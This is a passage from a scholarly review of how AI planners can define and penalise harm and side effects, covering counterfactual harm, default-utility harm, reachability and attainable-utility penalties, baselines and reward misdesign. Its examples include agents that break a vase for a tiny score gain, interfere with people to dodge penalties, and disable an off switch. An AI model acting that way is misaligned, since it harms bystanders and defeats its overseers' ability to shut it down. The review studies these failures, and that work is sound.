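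Richens and colleagues do not have a general rule for choosing between direct and total harm. In one of their cases, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots a captive she cannot rescue, to spare him death by torture. They want to conclude that the thief did harm and Alice did not, but the two cases have the same causal model with different labels, so they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. A person can make that judgement case by case, but a planner may score thousands of candidate plans, too many for someone to judge each one. Its designers therefore have to choose the baseline and the causal paths in advance, for situations they have not yet seen.

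### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example in the paper is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

In the causal model, three independent hidden traits settle what happens to a patient:

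- half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment,
- 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and
- 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

A patient on Treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, so she would have died untreated as well. A patient on Treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, and the baseline is no treatment, the figures are:

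| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit: recovers, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm: dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises recovery is indifferent between the two. Any harm aversion above zero makes it choose Treatment 1.

These harm figures come from the causal model and could not have come from a clinical trial. Suppose researchers know only that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with a treatment. Let *h* be the share who would recover untreated but die if treated. Then 0.5 − h recover either way, 0.3 + h recover only with the treatment, and 0.2 − h die either way. None of these shares can be negative, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.2. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both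 with and without the treatment.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. This guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as its designers intended, but can make it far too cautious. Assigning both treatments this bound of 0.2 gives each a score of 0.8 − 0.2λ. When λ is above 1.5, the agent prefers to leave patients untreated, even though Treatment 1 never harms anyone.

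A planner with a simulator can measure counterfactual harm directly by running the candidate plan and the baseline with the same random draws. However, the measurement is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the noise. Two world models can match every recorded outcome and still give different estimates of harm, since the patients who die after treatment may be ones who would have died anyway in one model but would have survived without treatment in the other.

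### What a harm penalty changes

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another example from the paper, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The baseline is to leave the investment unchanged.

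An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that subtracts a penalty for variance, a standard approach in finance, multiplies the investment while the penalty is small and cancels it once the penalty coefficient passes about 0.0031. It never makes the clever trade, which would leave Alice better off in every possible case, because she would still bear the market's ups and downs and the assistant treats them as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels the investment, because cancelling would lose Alice money whenever the market did well.

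The harm-averse assistant switches from the twenty-fold bet to the safe trade only when λ reaches about 11.9, which corresponds to a harm weight of nearly 13. Below that, it still makes the bet, exposing Alice to a loss of $2,000 in a market where she would otherwise have lost $100.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The baseline was a dose of zero, and utility was the improvement in symptoms. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

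The 90% is a share of a very small amount. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. This is why it took such a large λ to lower the dose by 2 mg. The model also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same without the drug, so it cancels out when harm is calculated. The trials cannot confirm this, for the same reason that they cannot reveal *h*. The result shows that near the best dose, a small gain in effect can bring a large proportional increase in harm, but it does not show that the usual dose hurts many patients.

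### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Designers might try to avoid causal models by penalising the right outcomes, for instance by scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual, because it averages a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action a, the context x and the outcome y. Ordinary rewards and costs are factual, and so are scores learned from human feedback.

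They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to such an action. The harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is above zero (Theorem 2). The person's own utility function becomes strictly harmful under some change in how actions lead to outcomes (Theorem 3), and the same is true of every factual objective (Theorem 4).

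For example, imagine a second hospital where the drugs have swapped roles, so that Treatment 1 kills allergic patients and Treatment 2 either cures or does nothing. The recovery rates are the same in both hospitals, and a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both. If the agent has to choose between the treatments, it does needless harm in the second hospital when its objective favours Treatment 1, and in the first when its objective favours Treatment 2. Retraining the agent after moving it between hospitals would not help, because the data from the two hospitals look alike.

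Theorems 3 and 4 assume that outcomes matter to the person, in the sense that the best outcome under any one action is better than the worst outcome under any other. The actions compared are the baseline and the others involved in each theorem (one in Theorem 3, two in Theorem 4). A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated violates this assumption, but few patients have that preference.

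Both theorems prove that a harmful change exists, but not how likely it is. Theorem 3 concerns ties, since an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility. The proofs also restrict the agent to the actions under comparison. Without this restriction, Theorem 4 would not hold for an objective that always favours the baseline, because the baseline has zero harm by definition. But an agent with this objective would be useless if the baseline is to do nothing.

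The drug model provides a less contrived case. A rule that penalises variance happened to choose lower, less harmful doses there. Richens and colleagues then added a source of variation that is large in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. With this change, the same rule chose a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the dose with the largest average effect.

Under Theorem 2, the harm penalty keeps working after a change only if the agent has the correct causal model of the new situation. The two hospitals show that outcome data may not be enough to find that model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent can still do damage if its model is wrong or it explores unsafely.

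### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues also define harm with causal models, but they compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms a person if

- the outcome leaves her below the default utility, and
- the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

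They use a broader notion of cause than "it would not have happened otherwise". An action also counts as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. In Bradley's example, the cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

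The default utility distinguishes harmful omissions from harmless ones. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is to have none, and Batman did not harm him by keeping them. Not tipping a waiter has the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues conclude that not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, who almost always gets a tip and depends on it, but not one in a European country where tips are not customary.

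Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add amounts. Where *d* is the default utility, *u* the utility of the actual outcome and *u*′ that of an alternative which the action prevented, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

and the alternative with the largest result counts. Suppose a meal costs $100, a tip of 20% is customary, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If Alice has only $5 on her and tips $5, the harm is zero, because she had nothing better to offer. If she tips $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although a tip of $30 would be best for the waiter.

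With recovery as the default, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die after taking it. Treatment 1 now harms 16%, because 80% of the 20% who die on it would have survived on Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues do not calculate a figure for leaving patients untreated, but the same reasoning gives 46%, which is the half who die untreated minus the 8% of that group whom neither drug would have saved.

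| Option | Recovery rate | Harm, compared with no treatment | Harm, with recovery as the default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that the rival definition assigns zero harm to no treatment, because a hospital that treats nobody would then be preferable to one that uses Treatment 2. This is true for an agent that only minimises harm. The harm-penalised utility also counts recoveries, so it ranks no treatment above Treatment 2 only when λ is greater than 3.

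Their second objection concerns a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction in the patient. If the guidelines set the baseline, the doctor took the baseline action and did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline is only a point of comparison, and using one doesn't imply moral approval of it. Anyone who wants to know whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no drug.

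Definitions of harm that use a broader notion of cause and a default outcome also have counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch the river. If his officer attempts a rescue, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, the second will. The officer stays, and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. The broader notion of cause allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. In another case, Alice steals money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. This restores Bob's original wealth, so if that is the default, the theft does not count as harming him.

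Neither definition gets every case right without help from the person who sets it up. The default utility has another drawback for a planner, because the harm of one plan depends on which other plans are available. Treatment 1 has a harm of 16% only because Treatment 2 exists, and without Treatment 2 the figure would be zero. A similar problem arises in one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, where a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. If the car could also have alerted him in time for him to steer clear, it strictly harmed him. A planner's search may never generate that third option, in which case the harm score leaves it out.

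The calculation can also be slow, because its worst-case running time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which the rival definition cannot handle.

### Equal odds of survival

Both definitions count Treatment 2 as more harmful, but a patient who only wants to survive has no reason to prefer Treatment 1. She doesn't know whether she is robust, resistant or allergic, and either drug gives her an 80% chance of survival. Treatment 2 is 10 percentage points more likely than Treatment 1 to kill her when she would otherwise have lived, but also 10 points more likely to save her when she would otherwise have died.

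Statisticians have been arguing over this in personalised medicine. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine*, showed that the choice of definition affects decisions. They contrast counterfactual harm, which depends on how an individual would have responded to each treatment, with what they call interventionist harm, which depends only on what experiments can observe. The two drugs differ in counterfactual harm but not in interventionist harm. According to Beckers and colleagues, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, and Sarvet and Stensrud agree with them.

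Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately, and they read "first do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight. Sarvet and Stensrud report in *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”* (2024) that Mueller and Pearl strongly object to the idea that a rational decision maker may well use the interventionist definition.

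Richens and colleagues reply more directly that people care about why something happened as well as what happened. They write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because a death from the drug and a death from the disease have different ethical implications. Alice might likewise mind losing money through her assistant's decisions more than losing it to the market.

This reply gives the doctor a reason to prefer Treatment 1, but it gives the patient one only if she shares the doctor's concern about causes. The difference matters when the odds are unequal. Suppose an improved Treatment 2 kills 15% of patients and cures the rest. Its harm is then 0.075, and with λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, which is less than the 0.8 for Treatment 1. The harm-averse agent still chooses Treatment 1, so five more patients in every hundred die than would with Treatment 2. Someone who thinks killing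 is worse than letting die may accept this, but a patient who only wants to live has good reason to object.

### Harm over several decisions

A planner makes many decisions in a row. Richens and colleagues sketched how to subtract a harm penalty at every step, and Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a full method for learning from recorded data. They count how often an action does harm instead of how much. The harm rate of action *a* in state *x* is the probability that a person in that state has a worse outcome under *a* than under a reference action *a*′. The agent then maximises the total over time of

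outcome − β × harm rate

where β sets the size of the penalty.

In the opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication in each of two rounds. Surgery has the higher total outcome both times, so the policy with the best total operates on everyone twice and reaches 18 + 12 = 30, but each time it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Using surgery first and medication second gives 18 + 11 = 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. Without discounting, any β above 0.5 makes the agent choose this safer policy.

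The method first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted data. Li and colleagues prove that, under several technical assumptions and with enough data, the learned policy comes close to the best one in both total score and harm.

The hard part is the first stage, for the same reason as in the drug trial: no record shows what the same person would have experienced under the other action. Li and colleagues get around this by assuming a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

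Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes under the action and the reference, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Say the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. If ρ is 0, the action harms 24% of people. If ρ is 0.5, it harms 16%, and as ρ approaches 1, it harms nobody. All three values fit the data equally well. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions hold up.

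In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, their method did the least harm of the four policies they compared, and its outcomes were second only to those of a policy that ignored harm. They also tested it on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. The ranges in the table cover assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
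|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.317 to 5.701 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Learned, β = 5 | 5.085 to 5.246 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Learned, β = 7 | 4.901 to 5.095 | 0.065 to 0.077 |

Compared with the policy that ignores harm, the penalty lowered the harm rate by 51% to 76% and the outcome by 6% to 19%. Even the most cautious version did much better than the recorded treatment on both measures.

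The harm rate compares only the immediate outcomes of each decision. If a drug helps this month but leaves the patient in a worse state next month, the later loss reduces the total outcome but does not count as harm. The test also provides little information about how uncertain the harm rates are. The policy that ignores harm has the same estimated harm rate, 0.268, at all three correlations, although by the formula this rate should generally change with ρ. The comparison therefore seems to show how the assumed correlation affects which policy the method learns, but not how many patients each policy would harm.

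## Harm that nobody listed: the side effects of plans

The definitions of harm to a person rely on the designers having written that person's well-being into the model. A plan can also damage things the designers never thought of, and the score leaves that damage out. Suppose the hospital robot has two routes to the ward, and it would knock over and break a vase on the shorter one. The longer route scores 8. The shorter one saves a second and scores 8.01. The formula has no term for vases, which gives them a value of zero, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.01, even though the designers never decided that a vase was worth less than a second.

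In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) quote a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues say that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may imply indifference to all the others, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the designers specify the stand-in with an astronomical number of bits. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, the same imperfect stand-in can still be useful.

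A side effect is a change that a plan makes to the world that is not part of its stated goal. Nobody can write a penalty for every possible side effect, so researchers have looked for more general rules.

### Conditions to leave alone

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They considered giving the agent a utility function, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Instead, they started with a planner that accepts any plan that reaches the goal, and added two kinds of condition to it.

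A "dont-disturb" condition is a statement that no action may make false. For the disk, it could be "this file is on backup tape, or it still exists", applied to every file. If W₀ is the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the *j*-th action, a plan of *n* actions satisfies the condition C when

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *n*

The agent only has to avoid new violations. If a private file is already readable at the start, the agent does not have to fix it. Doing nothing therefore satisfies all of these conditions, so any set of them is consistent.

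Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each condition. If an effect could violate a condition, the planner has four options:

- **Disavow:** keep the action if the effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, plan to prevent those circumstances.
- **Evade:** make another part of the condition true, so that the effect no longer violates it.
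- **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the planner considers deleting the only copy of a paper. It cannot disavow the effect, because the paper exists at the start, and it cannot confront the effect, because deletion always removes the paper. It must either copy the paper to tape first or not delete it. The check is fast, but ruling out actions may make the planner search much longer for a safe plan.

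A "restore" condition only has to hold again at the end. For example, the agent may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them afterwards. The planner first finds a safe plan for the main goal and then tries to add clean-up steps. If it cannot clean something up, it abandons that clean-up step and moves on to the next.

Weld and Etzioni made "dont-disturb" strict because they thought safety should override orders. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. In the planning loop, such plans never enter the permitted set. They made "restore" soft because a user who gives a direct order probably cares more about the result than about one file left uncompressed. With a soft condition, however, the planner ignores tidiness while it plans for the main goal, so it may choose an action whose mess it cannot clean up, even if a clean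 alternative exists.

Someone still has to write the conditions. A user who protects the files has done nothing for the vase.

### Goals that others can no longer reach

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) identifies side effects from the changes a plan makes instead of from a list of things to protect. It uses symbolic planning, which describes the world as a set of facts that are true or false, and each action by the facts it adds and deletes. A side effect is any change to these facts that the goal does not require. The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the fewest side effects.

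Their Canadian wildlife example shows why this rule is too crude. A robot truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from the tree, the wood and the fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, so it matters which ones.

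Klassen and colleagues define two kinds of side effect on other agents. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could reach a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach the goal by following its own policy, even if there is another way to reach it. Each lost goal or policy can carry a weight, such as the probability that the other agent will want that goal.

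To find the best plan, they translate the problem into one that existing planners can solve, in which actions have costs. For changed facts, the translation works like this:

1. Once the truck reaches its goal, the planner takes a special "end" action, and the truck can do nothing more.
2. The planner then has to tick off every fact outside the goal. Ticking off an unchanged fact is free, and ticking off a changed one costs 1.
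3. The new problem is solved when every fact has a tick, so the cheapest solution is the plan with the fewest side effects.

For the animals' goals, the planner saves a copy of the state in which the truck finishes. It lets an animal try to reach one of its goals from there, resets the state and moves on to the next goal. Ticking off a goal that the animal reached is free, while giving up on one costs its weight. In the wildlife example, the results were:

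| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Lost policies | Lost goals | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects considered | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Lost policies | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Lost goals | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising changed facts left four more facts unchanged but still blocked all three animal goals. In a problem adapted from a standard floor-tile benchmark, the same rule cut the changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

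Klassen and colleagues assume that the other agents act only after the truck has finished, and that the truck has a list of goals they might have. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, keep both assumptions but use reinforcement learning. When the agent finishes, they add the return that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. Its last reward becomes

α₁ × own reward + γα₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

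where s′ is the final state, V is a value function that some other agent might have, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward counts compared with the returns of others.

An earlier method, tested for comparison, preserves only what the agent itself could do later. In a shared kitchen, cooking with peanuts leaves traces that the agent can clean in one step or disinfect in two. An agent using the earlier method only cleaned, because it had no allergy itself, and the next cook, who was allergic, could not cook. The considerate agent disinfected the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent using the earlier method put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step.

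This reward also encourages the agent to help others. In one test, it used one step to turn on the oven, which saved the next cook two steps. Designers who only want to prevent harm can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that improvements add no reward. A high caring coefficient can also backfire. When the agent weighted a neighbour's garden ten times as heavily as its own reward, it gave up 50 units to build a fence around the garden. A third agent then had to take a longer path.

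Because the returns of others count only at the end, an agent that would leave a bad state behind may have a reason never to finish. This problem arises because the objective implicitly assigns zero to the value others get while the agent is running, just as AIXI implicitly assigns zero to death.

### Penalties for lost options

Relative reachability does not require a guess about what others want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce the agent's reward at every step to

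reward − β × d(s; s′)

where *s* is now the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state and β sets the size of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a well-chosen β allows that while stopping the agent from breaking a vase to save a second.

The deviation *d* depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if it needs *N* steps, where γ is a discount factor. If chance plays a part, R is the best average the agent can achieve. Relative reachability is then

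d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′; z) − R(s; z)}

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states *z*. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a robot can move freely in a room with two vases, and there is no discounting. With both vases intact, the robot can reach every state, including those with broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of the states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 (before multiplying by β). Breaking both raises it to 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, so it gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, and a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

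Averaging over states gives too little weight to repeated damage. In a room with ten vases, the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, and each further one adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. But this requires some of the information about human values that the measure was supposed to do without.

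Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might be asked to do. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could get on the *i*-th auxiliary reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

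new reward = reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and an action changes these to 3 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing by 6 + 4 = 10 gives 0.4. With the default λ of 0.67, the action's reward falls by about 0.27.

The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because most goals depend on the same things. A robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make many products, so the damage lowers the reward it could earn from almost any goal that involves the machine.

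The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve more than one that lets itself be shut down, so penalising only losses would not deter it. In a test, an agent using the full method left the switch alone, and one penalised only for losses disabled it.

Finishing a task also counts as a large change. Every auxiliary return is zero after the run ends, so the penalty equals the sum it is divided by, and the ratio is 1. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the penalty has weight λ, the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes when λ is above 1.

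### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

These penalties need a baseline, just as harm to a person does. Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in small grid worlds with conveyor belts. In an example that combines two of these worlds, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person and a vase towards a drop, where the vase will break. The robot's task is to take the vase off the belt.

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | Behaviour it can encourage |
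|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The sushi uneaten and the vase intact | Taking the sushi away from the person |
| Inaction throughout | The sushi eaten and the vase broken | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Inaction from the current step | The result of doing nothing instead of the latest action | Damage that comes later, or that inaction would have caused anyway |

When the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized for every irreversible change, even one that someone else makes. If a person eats the sushi, the robot can no longer reach a state where the sushi is intact, so it avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. In the sushi test, both relative reachability and attainable utility led to this interference and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is best. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the interference.

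If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot isn't penalized when the sushi is eaten, because that happens in the baseline too. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting its reward for rescuing the vase, the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it fall. Relative reachability with discounting scored 0 for this reason, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Relative reachability without discounting avoided the problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so wasn't penalized.

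The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in both cases, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties did well on both tests with this baseline.

However, a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts another vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the comparison never penalises the robot for the damage. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by projecting both states forwards, assuming the robot does nothing more, and comparing the two futures.

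The projection does not help when doing nothing would cause damage. If a vase is about to fall off the belt, the robot can smash it with little or no extra penalty. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

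Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed one part of their method at a time. The full version, which uses a stepwise baseline, passed all five of their tests. The agent stopped an already moving pallet when they used the starting state as the baseline, and put a rescued vase back on the belt when they used inaction throughout. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, but penalises only changes for the worse. If Turner and colleagues' argument is right, this would remove the protection for the off switch.

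### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

A side effect, as defined so far, is any change outside the goal, even one that the plan depends on. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy, can permit harm as a by-product of pursuing a goal but not as a means to it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turned the doctrine into a test for plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019).

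In two well-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, the agent can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a track where it kills one man. In the second, the agent can push a big man off a footbridge, and his body stops the trolley. If each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, both plans total 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing totals 1 − 5 = −4. A planner that adds up outcomes therefore recommends acting in both cases.

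Under the doctrine, a plan is permissible if

1. none of its actions is bad in itself,
2. its goal includes something good,
3. its goal includes nothing bad,
4. none of the harm is a means to the goal, and
5. the final state is good on balance.

The program checks condition 4 by removing a harmful effect from the plan's actions and running the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means. The plan to pull the lever passes because the five people still survive if the man on the side track lives. The plan to push the big man fails because the trolley kills the five if he isn't dead on the track. It also fails condition 1, because Lindner and colleagues classify pushing as bad in itself.

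Whether pushing passes condition 4 depends on how the designers describe the world. In this model, "dead on the track" is a single fact. If "on the track" and "dead" were separate facts, the program could remove the death and leave the body blocking the trolley. The death would then not be a means, so pushing would pass condition 4. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

The test can also be slow. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing either one alone leaves the room lit, so the program may have to try many combinations of effects. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially. This is a serious problem for a planner with thousands of candidate plans.

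The doctrine does not detect harm that nobody listed, because someone has to mark each fact as good or bad beforehand. It also does not count temporary harm unless the designers add a fact to record it. A plan that breaks something and then repairs it can pass, although a "dont-disturb" condition would rule it out.

### Side effects missing from the model

The truck in the wildlife example could spare the animals only because its model included oil. In the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that an inaccurate or incomplete model can hide side effects from the planner. If the model cannot represent a broken vase, a plan that breaks one appears to change nothing. If the model includes the vase but wrongly predicts that the robot can't break it, even an explicit instruction to protect the vase may not help.

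The paper predicts that incomplete goals will become more common as planners use models learned from data. Someone who builds a model by hand has to think about what each action does, while the user of a learned model may not know which facts it contains. But a detailed learned model may include an object the user forgot to mention in the goal, such as a vase, and a side-effect penalty could then protect it. The paper therefore recommends learning more effects of each action than the task requires. It contains no experiments, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

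### Larger tests

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond grid worlds. Attainable utility preservation has scaled somewhat better. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a later version with a single auxiliary reward worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated game environment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary returns with scores from other language models, which cut ethical violations in one text game from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward. This result supports the general form of the penalty, but not the original calculation.

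For language-model agents, researchers have mostly measured side effects instead of building penalties against them, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out. Three benchmarks from late 2026 give agents ordinary, harmless requests:

- SABench, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), has 201 tasks and looks for changes that the user did not authorise. It checks every step that changes something, as a "dont-disturb" condition does, and not just the final state.
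- *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents complete a request by disrupting a program that was already running.
- *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts the cases in which a coding agent completes its task and also does harm, using a separate automatic test for each.

These benchmarks can show that an agent causes side effects, but they do not test whether a reachability or attainable-utility penalty would prevent those effects. Their designers also decide in advance what counts as damage in each task, so the benchmarks leave out the hardest part of the problem.

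## Weighing harm against benefit

Designers who have settled what counts as harm still have to decide how much benefit makes up for it. The harm weight expresses that decision as an exchange rate: with a weight of *w*, one unit of harm cancels *w* units of benefit. The hospital robot's plans then have these scores:

- Wait: 0
- Careful: 4 − *w*
- Fast: 10 − 2*w*

Fast and Wait tie when 10 − 2*w* = 0, which gives a break-even weight of 5. The robot drives at full speed below that weight and stands still above it. Careful never has the highest score, because it scores less than Fast until the weight reaches 6, where both score −2 and Wait scores 0.

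Translating a weight of 5 into events makes it easier to tell whether it is cautious. Suppose the harm of 2 for Fast stands for a one-in-ten chance of an injury with a harm of 20. At a weight of 5, the injury subtracts 100 points, which equals the benefit of ten fast deliveries. Designers who choose a weight just below 5 therefore accept one injury for every ten deliveries, a rate no hospital would tolerate.

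### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this kind of translation for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that train cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight sanity checks for a reward function. The first four look for definite faults:

1. The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its results.
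2. It ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. Trained agents exploit a loophole in it.

The other four check for warning signs: the reward leaves out an outcome that matters, it counts an outcome twice, its designers tuned it by trial and error, or their published description of the task is incomplete.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used objectives that rewarded particular ways of driving. One of these objectives penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

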